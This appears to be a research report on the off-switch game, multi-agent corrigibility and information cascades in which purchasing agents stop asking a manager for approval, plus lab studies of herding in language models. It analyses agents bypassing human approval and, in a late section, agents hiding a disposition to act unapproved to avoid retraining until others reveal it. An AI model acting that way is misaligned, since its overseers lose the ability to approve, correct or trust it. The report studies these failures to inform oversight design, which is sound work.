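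The agent may also have little to gain by waiting. If the standard deviation and β are both 1,000 euros, an agent that expects a payment to break even gains about 207 euros on average by waiting. An agent that expects to gain 480 euros from the payment still does better by waiting, but only by about 7 euros, so it would pay without asking if the question took up ten euros' worth of the manager's time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a cost of communication to the model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, and find that an agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

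In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the agent learns the human's tastes from her earlier choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 slightly unreliable choices in each. An agent that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, which suggests that designers should not make agents as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait but less able to pick out actions worth proposing, and the second effect was stronger when it had more actions to choose from.

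### Beliefs that do not follow a bell curve

A payment to a supplier with new bank details is probably fine, but there is a small chance that a thief will get the money, so a bell curve doesn't describe its value well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, covers any belief the agent might have about an action's value and any pattern of human error. The agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

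Suppose the payment has a 90% chance of gaining 1,000 euros and a 10% chance of losing 5,000. Paying without asking is worth 400 euros on average. If the manager decides correctly 80% of the time in both cases, she prevents an expected loss of 400 euros (10% × 80% × 5,000) and blocks an expected gain of 180 (90% × 20% × 1,000). Waiting is therefore worth 620 euros on average.

Now suppose that she still recognises 80% of good payments but only 30% of bad ones, because the thief's invoices look convincing. She now prevents an expected loss of 150 euros but still blocks an expected gain of 180, so the agent does better to pay without asking. Her overall accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 75%, but she misses too many of the rare, expensive mistakes for her approval to be worth seeking.

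Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as someone who sometimes wants the worst outcome. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is counterintuitive, which seems fair, but the arithmetic would be the same if the human made mistakes because of tiredness.

### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the models so far, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and shows that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

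In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or do nothing. Running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
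|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, she can't learn from the question which code it has written. On version 1.0 the two payoffs average −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 they average 2, so she agrees. With these decisions, the overall average payoff is 1.

They can do better if the agent runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, because she then knows that any code it asks about is for the new version. She refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash worth −5, and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, the highest of any plan.

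Giving the human more information may not make the agent ask more. In a variant with three system versions, if the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the agent to ask about both kinds of code. If she sees the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent asks about only one kind. A limited message channel can also make the agent ask less often.

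However, Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best plans if the agent knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. This is a reason for the purchasing agent to attach the contract to its question.

The best plan in this model gives the human the highest possible payoff, even though the agent sometimes bypasses her. Garber and colleagues argue that the bypassing still matters because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead gives the agent a small set of separate objectives designed to guarantee that it defers even when neither the agent nor the human sees everything. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to many steps, so that an agent can learn when to ask while a human learns when to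 check.

### Several agents that can each wait

In the multi-agent off-switch game, which Agrawal and colleagues presented at AAMAS 2026, each agent has the same three choices. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others had switched themselves off.

The definition of corrigibility for a group uses Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch itself off than wait.

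The earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives payoffs for the example of two nations whose AI systems watch for cyberattacks. Both systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. In each cell, the first number is system A's payoff and the second is system B's:

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
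| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B switches off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it prefers to wait and is individually corrigible. The same is true of B. If both wait, their governments can coordinate, and each system gets 6. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore equilibria, though both acting is worse. If A is sure that B will not switch off, it does better by acting when it thinks the chance that B will act is above two in three.

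This table is only an illustration, since the two nations have different interests. In the formal model, everyone receives the same payoff, as in the original game, although the agents may disagree about what it will be. This shared payoff removes the problem in one case. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. The result holds for any number of agents. For example, if two purchasing agents handle payments to unrelated suppliers, the second payment adds the same amount to the total whatever the first agent does, so it can't affect the first agent's choice.

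The result fails if the value of both agents acting differs from the sum of the values of their separate actions. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, the threshold for waiting is 0.5, and there is an extra benefit of 0.15 if both agents act. For the purchasing agent described earlier, these numbers correspond to an expected gain of 400 euros, a threshold of 500 euros, and a new discount of 150 euros when two payments go to the same supplier.

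The agent waits for approval if it expects to be the only one paying. If it expects the other agent to pay too, its own payment will bring in 550 euros on average, which is above the threshold, so it pays without asking. If the other agent is in the same position, it is an equilibrium for both to pay without approval. In general, an agent that expects another to act should compare what its own action would add with the waiting threshold.

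Waiting can also fail because agents distrust each other's plans. In the conference paper, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation and β of 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Each agent would wait if the other switched off. But if the first agent waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to make a loss. To prevent this, the first agent launches its own campaign without asking. The second agent would wait if the first did, but because the first launches, the second does too. By their own estimates, the agents get −0.10 and 0.10, but would have got 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

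Both examples start close to the threshold, so a small change is enough to make the agent stop waiting. An agent that expected to gain only 100 euros would keep waiting unless the discount exceeded 400. But Agrawal and colleagues also found the failure with several other ways of combining payoffs, and they regard exactly additive values as the exception.

These failures are strategic. The discount alone makes the purchasing agent stop waiting. Its beliefs about what the manager wants and how often she makes mistakes are unchanged, and it still expects its own payment to gain 400 euros. The company could remove the problem by having the manager approve both payments together. Agrawal and colleagues similarly suggest keeping payoffs close to additive or rewarding agents for waiting together. Beliefs stay fixed throughout their analysis, but they note that if agents chose in turn, the first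 to move might show the others that it was willing to wait.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied a simpler game in which two agents can each ask a human. When the agents can't interfere with each other, they ask more as the human becomes more reliable. When they are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases an agent asks less as the human becomes more reliable. For some combinations of beliefs, both agents asking is the only equilibrium, and a designer could aim for those combinations. But Dable-Heath and colleagues wonder whether agents that keep learning might "learn their way" out of them.

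Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a related limit of the original game, which is that the agent can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If the agent had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. A log of other agents' choices could be such a source. The next section covers agents that update their beliefs by reading one.

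## A cascade model of refusing to defer

Suppose a purchasing agent reads the payments log before deciding whether to wait. Its decision depends on what it believes about the human, as in the off-switch game, and those beliefs depend on what earlier agents chose, as in the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues leave this case open, so the combination below is this report's own illustration, built from published results. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them in real agents.

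The agent can use the log to judge both whether the manager would like the payment and whether she wants agents to ask her about payments of that kind. She may be happy with nearly every advance and still want to hear about each one first, because she has to explain them to the auditors. Or she may hate interruptions and expect agents to drop anything doubtful. A payment made without a question is some evidence on both points. The first belief determines how useful her check is, and the second determines how much of a burden the question is to her.

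### Would she like the payment?

Suppose every payment in the log is an advance to a new supplier, so all the agents are judging the same kind of payment. Amounts are in units of 1,000 euros. Before it opens the log, the agent expects an advance to break even. Its belief is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and it sets β, the human-error parameter, to 1. It waits as long as the mean is within a certain distance of zero. That distance is the variance divided by 2β, which is 0.5 at this point.

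The agent then treats each refusal to defer as a noisy report that such payments are worth 1. The noise has a variance of 5, so a single report is weak evidence. Bayes' rule weights the starting belief and each report by one over its variance, so the starting belief gets a weight of 1 and each refusal gets a weight of 1/5. After n refusals, the agent's belief has a mean of n/(n + 5) and a variance of 5/(n + 5).

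| Refusals in the log | Mean | Variance | The agent waits if the mean is at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.417 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.357 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | Pay |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.278 | Pay |

The agent still asks the manager after two refusals, but after three it pays without asking, even though it expects to gain only 375 euros and puts the chance that she would object at roughly one in three.

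The refusals make the agent more optimistic and more certain. If they raised the mean but left the variance at 1, it would take six of them, rather than three, to stop the agent waiting. The agent waits until the number of refusals exceeds the noise variance divided by the product of 2β and the reported value. This threshold is 5/2 here. When the starting mean is zero, the agent's initial uncertainty doesn't affect the threshold, because an agent that starts out less sure has more reason to wait but also gives the log more weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. The threshold does depend on β, which reflects the agent's opinion of the manager. With β at 0.5 the agent would still wait after five refusals, and with β at 0.1 after twenty-five.

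An agent might also take the refusals as a sign that the others thought the manager careless. If two refusals led it to raise β from 1 to above 1.25, it would stop waiting after two refusals instead of three.

This becomes a cascade if each agent also has a private hint, as strong as a single refusal, that such payments are worth either 1 or −1. With two or three refusals in the log, the agent pays if its hint is favourable and waits if it is not, so later agents can still learn from its choice. With four, it pays whatever its hint, so the fifth and all later refusals add no information. An agent that understood this would ignore any refusals after the fourth.

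The example can't explain the first refusals. An agent with an empty log and one favourable hint would wait, because one hint is below the threshold of two and a half. The first agents to pay without asking must have had stronger evidence, a lower opinion of the manager, or some reason unrelated to her wishes, such as a deadline or a software fault. If it was a fault, later agents are treating log entries as evidence of her wishes when they aren't. So a cascade on this question needs one of these causes to start it, while a cascade on whether she wants to be asked can start from ordinary hints.

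Everything above depends on β being greater than zero. If the agent believes that the manager never errs and that asking is free, it will wait however many refusals are in the log, because *The Off-Switch Game* proves that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting. The bell curve always leaves some chance that the payment is bad, and the manager would stop it in exactly those cases. But the benefit of waiting shrinks quickly, from about 399 euros with an empty log to 36 euros after ten refusals, 1.50 euros after thirty and a small fraction of a cent after a hundred. If a question takes ten euros' worth of the manager's time, the agent would still ask after seventeen refusals but not after eighteen. Since questions are never quite free, the theorem offers little protection in practice.

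### Does she want to be asked?

The second question, whether the manager wants to be asked, has only two answers, so the odds from the worked example of a cascade apply. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start and each agent's hint is right 70% of the time. After two agents refuse to defer, the odds are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, that she does not want to be asked, so a third agent pays even if its own hint suggests that she does.

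Now suppose that all the agents see one answer from the manager saying that she does want to hear about advances. Such an answer might be right only 90% of the time, since she may be in an unusual mood or the agents may misunderstand her. It multiplies the odds in favour of asking by 9, so 5.4 to 1 against becomes about 1.7 to 1 for. Her answer therefore outweighs the two refusals, however many agents copied them.

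It also makes the agents' hints matter again. At odds of 1.7 to 1, the next agent asks the manager when its own hint favours asking, and pays otherwise. If the manager does want questions, there is only a 9% chance that the next two agents both have misleading hints and restart the cascade. Otherwise at least one of them asks, and the manager gives another answer.

An agent that makes naive inferences is much harder to correct. If it sees ten refusals and counts each as a separate piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times and gets odds of about 4,784 to 1 that she does not want to be asked. Her answer lowers the odds to 532 to 1, and the agent still pays without asking. It would take four such answers to reverse its conclusion, and sixteen if the log held forty refusals.

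The two questions also interact. Return to the agent that thinks the manager never errs, and suppose that an unwelcome question costs the company 300 euros in delay and lost time while a welcome one costs nothing. The agent can compare what her check is worth with what the question is likely to cost:

| Refusals in the log | Value of her check | Chance that she does not want to be asked | Expected cost of asking | Choice |
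|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 399 euros | 50% | 150 euros | Ask |
| 1 | 287 euros | 70% | 210 euros | Ask |
| 2 | 213 euros | 84% | 253 euros | Pay |

Two refusals are now enough to stop an agent that has complete faith in her judgement. The table probably overstates the effect, because it counts each refusal twice at full strength. If an earlier agent skipped the question because it had read that she dislikes questions, its choice is weak evidence about whether the payment was good. A careful agent would divide the evidence between the two explanations.

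### Asking produces answers and refusing does not

When an agent asks, the manager replies, and later agents can learn from her reply if they can see it. When an agent pays without asking, the manager usually says nothing, because she may not know there was anything to comment on. She can therefore correct a cascade towards refusing only by commenting without being asked.

As a result, a mistaken belief that she does not want questions lasts longer than a mistaken belief that she does. Suppose all her answers go into the log and are right 90% of the time. If agents wrongly believe that she wants questions, they ask, and she tells them to stop. They may misunderstand one reply and keep asking for a while, but every further question brings another reply. If they wrongly believe that she does not want questions, they stop asking and so get no more replies that could correct them. A single misunderstanding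 can cause this. Suppose the first agent asks, and she answers so curtly that every agent concludes she would rather not hear from them. The odds are then 27 to 7 against asking, so the next agent pays even if its own hint favours a question, and so does every agent after it.

When hints are right 70% of the time, no group of agents keeps asking forever if the manager does not want questions, but about 19% of groups stop asking for good if she does. Roughly half of those cases begin with the first two agents not asking, and most of the others begin with a misunderstood reply to one of the first two agents. In the basic model, where nobody ever answers, 15.5% of groups settle on the wrong choice, whether or not she wants questions. Making her answers visible therefore prevents groups from asking forever when she doesn't want questions, but slightly increases the share that stop asking when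 she does.

Psychologists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. A learner that returns to what it likes and avoids what it dislikes will discover its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the idea to learners that choose the disliked option less often rather than never. So agents that still ask occasionally would not be entirely free of the bias.

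Sharing private evidence would not fully solve this problem. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study agents that have no private evidence. Each agent sees every earlier choice and its result, picks whichever of two options looks better, and adds its own result to the record. All but a few agents may still choose the worse option, because an option that nobody tries produces no new results.

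*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recalls the simplest case in which a group abandons the better option. Agents try each option once, and by chance the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero and the other's will always be above zero, so nobody tries the better one again. If asking turned out well 80% of the time and not asking 60%, this would happen to 12% of groups (20% × 60%). Banihashem and colleagues show that the failure also occurs with more initial trials, and when agents are pessimistic about options they know little about. A small share of optimists helps a great deal, since they keep trying the neglected option and everyone else sees the results.

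The payments log is also biased because it lists only payments, so it omits questions that the manager has not yet answered or has answered with a no. Suppose ten agents each have an advance to make on Monday and half of them ask first. She replies on Tuesday and stops two of the five payments. On Monday evening the log shows five payments made without a question and none made with one. By Wednesday it shows five without and three with. An agent that did not correct for this bias would overestimate the share of its predecessors that had refused to defer, especially on Monday.

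How much this matters depends on what the agent knows about the missing entries. In a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), described in Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, agents see how many others took one of two actions but not how many took the other, and have no idea how many came before them. A cascade can form only on the visible action, and in a large population it forms whether that action is right or wrong. Herrera and Hörner (2013) found that cascades can form on either action if agents have some idea of their place in the order. An agent that knows thirty others have handled advances this week, but finds only five in the log, can infer that most of the rest asked or dropped the payment.

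### Refusals by copies of one model

So far each agent's errors have been independent of the others'. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share errors, and a formula shows how much less their refusals are then worth. If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, then n refusals contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation for yes-or-no votes. The average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of a yes. Correlation adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for every pair of votes, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would be equally reliable.

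Ten refusals count as ten if r is zero and as one if r is one. For values in between, the total cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied ceilings of this kind for numerical estimates and called them "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models and found that they counted as two effective votes.

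For the bell-curve example the formula is exact if the noise in the reports is equally correlated, and it changes the outcome considerably. The agent stops waiting once it has more than 2.5 independent refusals:

| Correlation r | Ten refusals are worth | Ceiling | Refusals needed before the agent stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
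| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | No number is enough |

An agent that knew its predecessors were near-copies of one another could therefore still wait for the manager after reading a log of any length. An agent that ignored the correlation between them would stop waiting after three refusals, whatever the true value of r.

The relevant correlation is between the agents' errors, not their choices. If the manager dislikes questions and every agent correctly infers this, they will all choose alike without sharing any error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses this problem in repeated judgments by a single model. It computes the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items, because pooling them would make an accurate model look highly correlated merely for being right each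 time. Applying this to the purchasing agents would mean comparing their choices across cases in which someone has established what the manager wanted.

Copying requires a separate discount, so the n in the formula should include only agents whose own evidence affected their choice. Suppose the log shows forty refusals, the last thirty-eight are copies, and the first two agents run on the same model with r at 0.5. The log is then equivalent to about one and a third independent refusals.

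### What the argument assumes

The argument that agents could reason their way into a cascade of refusals depends on several premises. Each premise fails under certain conditions, which a designer could check for and sometimes create.

- **Agents can see that others skipped an available check.** This fails if the log is hidden, or if it records payments but not whether the agent asked. Agents could then still learn that advances are common, but nothing about questions.

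- **They treat what they see as evidence.** The premise fails for an agent that ignores the log. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that all thirteen models they tested followed earlier agents' choices of songs, although a model might follow a count without inferring anything from it.

- **They do not already know what the human wants.** A clear rule, or a recent instruction that covers the case, leaves nothing to infer.

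- **The earlier agents served the same person in the same kind of case.** If half the entries come from a department whose manager is known for her impatience, they are poor evidence about anyone else. The premise also fails if her wishes have changed since.

- **Earlier agents skipped the question because of evidence about her wishes.** They may instead have been racing for a shared budget or copying a trick. Suppose half of all agents would skip the question whatever they had read. Each refusal then multiplies the odds by only 1.3 instead of 2.3, and it takes four in a row, not two, to outweigh a later agent's own hint. An agent that does not know how common such motives are will give the refusals too much weight.

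- **No agent has decisive private evidence.** An agent with a signed note from the manager would ask whatever the log showed, and its question could be informative to others. In a model by Callander and Hörner (2009), which Bikhchandani and colleagues compare to tourists and a local choosing a restaurant, it can even be right to follow the minority. Tourists copy whoever went before them, so the one person who chose differently is probably the local.

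- **Agents' reasons stay private.** This fails if each agent attaches its evidence to its log entry. It may not fail if the evidence is merely available on request. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when it costs even a little to find out a predecessor's reasons, agents eventually stop bothering and simply copy the choice, so wrong cascades remain possible.

- **Asking has a cost, or the human may err.** For the question of whether she would like the payment, the premise fails only with β at zero and free questions. A β close to zero merely lengthens the run of refusals that it takes.

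- **The human stays silent, or agents cannot see her answers.** She could break the cascade by commenting on payments that nobody asked her about, provided that her comments reach agents other than the one that made the payment.

A cascade resists correction only if agents also count copied refusals as independent evidence. If they don't, a wrong cascade can still last indefinitely when nobody intervenes, but one clear answer is enough to break it.

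### Agents that hide a disposition until others show it

A group of agents could also stop asking, one after another, without learning anything about the manager. Suppose some of them were already disposed to act without approval but hid this, because an agent that stood out might be retrained or replaced. Each would start skipping questions once enough others had done so. Timur Kuran's *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) explains political revolutions the same way. People who privately oppose a regime pretend to support it, and each has a threshold, the number of open opponents at which joining them feels safe.

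Suppose fifteen of a hundred purchasing agents have such a disposition, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 14. The first pays without asking for approval even though no other agent has done so. That is enough for the second to do the same, and those two are enough for the third. Soon all fifteen are paying without approval. If the second agent's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would follow the first, and the log would contain one refusal among a hundred agents. The two groups differ only in one agent's threshold, and nobody could have told them apart by their behaviour before the first refusal.

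Here the willingness to show a disposition spreads, but the number of agents that have the disposition stays at fifteen. The other eighty-five keep asking, because seeing others skip questions gives them no reason to stop. In an information cascade, by contrast, no agent needs to have a bad disposition, and all hundred may stop asking because they are trying to do what the manager wants.

A message from the manager saying that she wants to hear about advances would break most information cascades. It would have little effect on the fifteen agents, which already knew that and were waiting until they would not be acting alone. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter could give a clear and believable statement of the manager's wishes to agents that have stopped asking, then check whether they start again. The test is not conclusive, because an agent with a hidden disposition might take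 the message as a sign that someone was watching and hide its disposition again.

Small shocks can easily break an ordinary information cascade. In Kuran's model, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, they usually have no effect, and matter only when the group is near a tipping point. The first few refusals in an information cascade appear in the log, so the manager can respond to them while the evidence behind the cascade is still thin. With hidden dispositions, the rate of refusals can stay at zero until shortly before it jumps, giving the manager little warning. The jump is faster if agents learn of each other's choices quickly, and it happens in a single step if their thresholds are all the same, as they could well be for copies of one model.

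Researchers have found single models behaving well when they seemed to be watched and differently when they did not, which makes hidden dispositions plausible. The cascade model also requires that agents hold such a disposition back until they have seen enough others act on it, and this is still a conjecture.

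## Laboratory experiments on cascades, with people and with language models

Economists began testing cascades on people within a few years of the 1992 papers. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns containing two kinds of ball. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of the first kind, and two-thirds in the other were of the second. Subjects did not know which urn was in use. Each in turn privately saw one ball from it and then announced a guess about which urn it was, earning money if the guess was correct. This is the two-choice model with evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, so two matching guesses are enough to start a cascade. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses gave people a good reason to join one.

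People still join cascades less readily than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 such experiments. Real players make mistakes, so their guesses are weaker evidence than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker therefore used the data to estimate how often following others would actually have earned players more. To maximize her winnings, a player should go against her own ball whenever it is more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Players usually failed to follow others when doing so was the better choice but contradicted their own evidence. In those cases they earned 53% of what they could have, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

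Researchers disagree somewhat about the size of this effect. In a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) measured the success of social learning differently. They confirmed that people depart from rational behaviour, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had estimated.

A reluctance of this size can change what people guess in the urn experiment. After two matching guesses and one contrary ball, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that the guesses are right, so a person who insists on better odds will go by her own ball. If everyone did this, and knew that the others did, a cascade would need a lead of three guesses instead of two, and one cascade in nine would be wrong instead of one in five. People's stubbornness thus partly corrects the externality that makes cascades wasteful. But the third person does worse when she draws a contrary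 ball, because she is right one time in three when she could have been right two times in three by following the others.

### Models that know the odds

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) is the closest copy of the urn experiment for language models. It covers nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in three invented jobs. As a doctor, the model chose between two diagnoses that were equally likely at the start. It was given one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the opinions of one to three colleagues, who were each right equally often. As a lawyer, it predicted acquittal or conviction from evidence and opinions that were right 55% of the time, and as an investment analyst, it classified start-ups with evidence that was right 70% of the time. The prompt included all these figures and an instruction to reason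 step by step.

The models usually chose the answer that the evidence favoured. They did so in 85% to 94% of trials, depending on the task, when the margin was narrowest, and in nearly all trials when the evidence was stronger. Their stated confidence also rose with the strength of the evidence, roughly as it should. When their own evidence and a colleague's opinion cancelled out, the models followed their own evidence 54% of the time in the medical task, 61% in the investment task and 40% in the legal one.

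The experimenters also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of one means that the model changed its confidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and a lower weight means that it changed it too little. The weight works as a power. A model that gives a weight of 1.55 to an opinion with odds of 55 to 45 treats those odds as if they were 58 to 42. The last two columns convert each weight in this way:

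| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each opinion | Own evidence treated as | Each opinion treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% accurate | 58% accurate |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% accurate | 61% accurate |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |

The models gave other people's opinions too much weight only in the legal task. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets this as a switch, under high uncertainty, from weighing evidence to yielding to something like social pressure. That may be right, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the models adjusted too little to the stated accuracy of an opinion. The stated accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, while the models behaved as if it ranged only from 58% to 65%. This would make them overrate weak opinions and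 underrate strong ones. The three tasks also differed in subject, so the result could be specific to law.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that the language models they tested hardly followed others. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Traders acted in turn on an asset that was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Each trader said in advance what it would do after a favourable signal and after an unfavourable one. This revealed cascades directly, because a trader whose private signal no longer matters gives the same answer in both cases.

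A trader's best choice depends on how the price responds to trades. If the price adjusts fully after every trade, it already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is its own signal, which it should always use. If the price moves too slowly, following a run of purchases can be profitable. If the price stays at 50, the numbers match the earlier worked example of a cascade, so once purchases lead sales by two, the next trader should buy regardless of its signal.

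| Price | When following the others was best | Models that traded on their own signal | Professionals who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved fully | Never | 61% | 46% |
| Moved slowly | In just over a third of the models' decisions | 97% | 51% |
| Stayed at 50 | In about a third of the models' decisions | Over 99% | Not tested |

Hansen and Lee conclude that the models were more rational than people, but they call it rational to trade on one's own signal even when following the others would earn more. When the price was fixed, the models followed their own signals in nearly every decision, including the roughly one-third in which this was a mistake.

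In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal alone, which led to the mistake. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had sold and the price had fallen to 15.52. A model considering an unfavourable signal reasoned that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30 and was a bargain. Including the evidence in the price would have given a value of about 7. This error also explains why models traded against the crowd when they ignored their signals.

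The models could follow others in a variant where they were told in the prompt when following was the best choice. With a fixed price, following was best in 51% of decisions, and the models followed in 44%. With a slow-moving price, their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Changes that should have made no difference also had a large effect. When red stood for a favourable signal and green for an unfavourable one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. It is therefore risky to draw general conclusions from any single prompt.

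In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), agents decided whether to buy a new car after seeing earlier buyers' choices and a private message of known reliability. Their beliefs changed less than Bayes' rule implies when the message agreed with what they already believed, and more when it contradicted it. They therefore needed a stronger record of earlier choices than a rational agent would before they ignored their own message, much like the people in the urn experiments.

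Even so, anything that controls such agents' private evidence can manipulate their choices. Arghal and colleagues had another model set the reliability of each agent's message. When this model's goal was to sell the car whatever its quality, and the car was bad, it reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%. It could not lie or hide the record, and did this largely by making the messages less precise. A purchasing agent with only a vague hint about the manager's wishes is in a similar position, because a short log of other agents' choices is enough to outweigh the hint.

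### Models that choose songs

In the experiments described so far, the models seem to resist following others as much as people do, or more. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, gave a very different result. It adapts the Music Lab, a well-known study in which people listened to unknown songs and could download them, sometimes after seeing how often others had done so. The experiment used 48 new songs written by a music generator, so that no model could have seen them in training. The agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles from the full list, read those lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each song.

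For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the others. Their choices show how much the songs appeal to that model without a crowd to follow. In the condition Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence, eight groups of 720 other agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their own group, with the titles in random order. Under strong influence, eight more groups of the same size saw these counts with the most recommended songs at the top. The groups never saw one another, so those in each condition were in effect repeated runs of the same experiment. The study used 168,480 agents in all.

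Visible counts changed what every model recommended. The distance between a group's recommendations and those of the independent agents was, on average, about nine times as large as in the human study under weak influence and about four times as large under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour somewhat. The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all songs of

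p × ln(p / q)

where p is a song's share of the recommendations in the group and q is its share among the independent agents. Suppose there were only two songs and independent agents divided evenly between them. A group that split 70 to 30 would score 0.08, and one that split 90 to 10 would score 0.37. The second group has moved twice as far from an even split, but its score is four and a half times as high.

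The ratio is smaller under strong influence probably because sorting the list affected people more than it affected the models. Human listeners tended to choose from the top of the list regardless of what was there, whereas most of the models, when they saw no counts, picked about equally from all parts of it.

With visible counts, a song could also do well in one group and poorly in another, whereas two sets of independent agents running on the same model would give each song almost the same share. The early agents contributed a lot to these differences. In all 13 models under strong influence, and in 12 under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only under strong influence.

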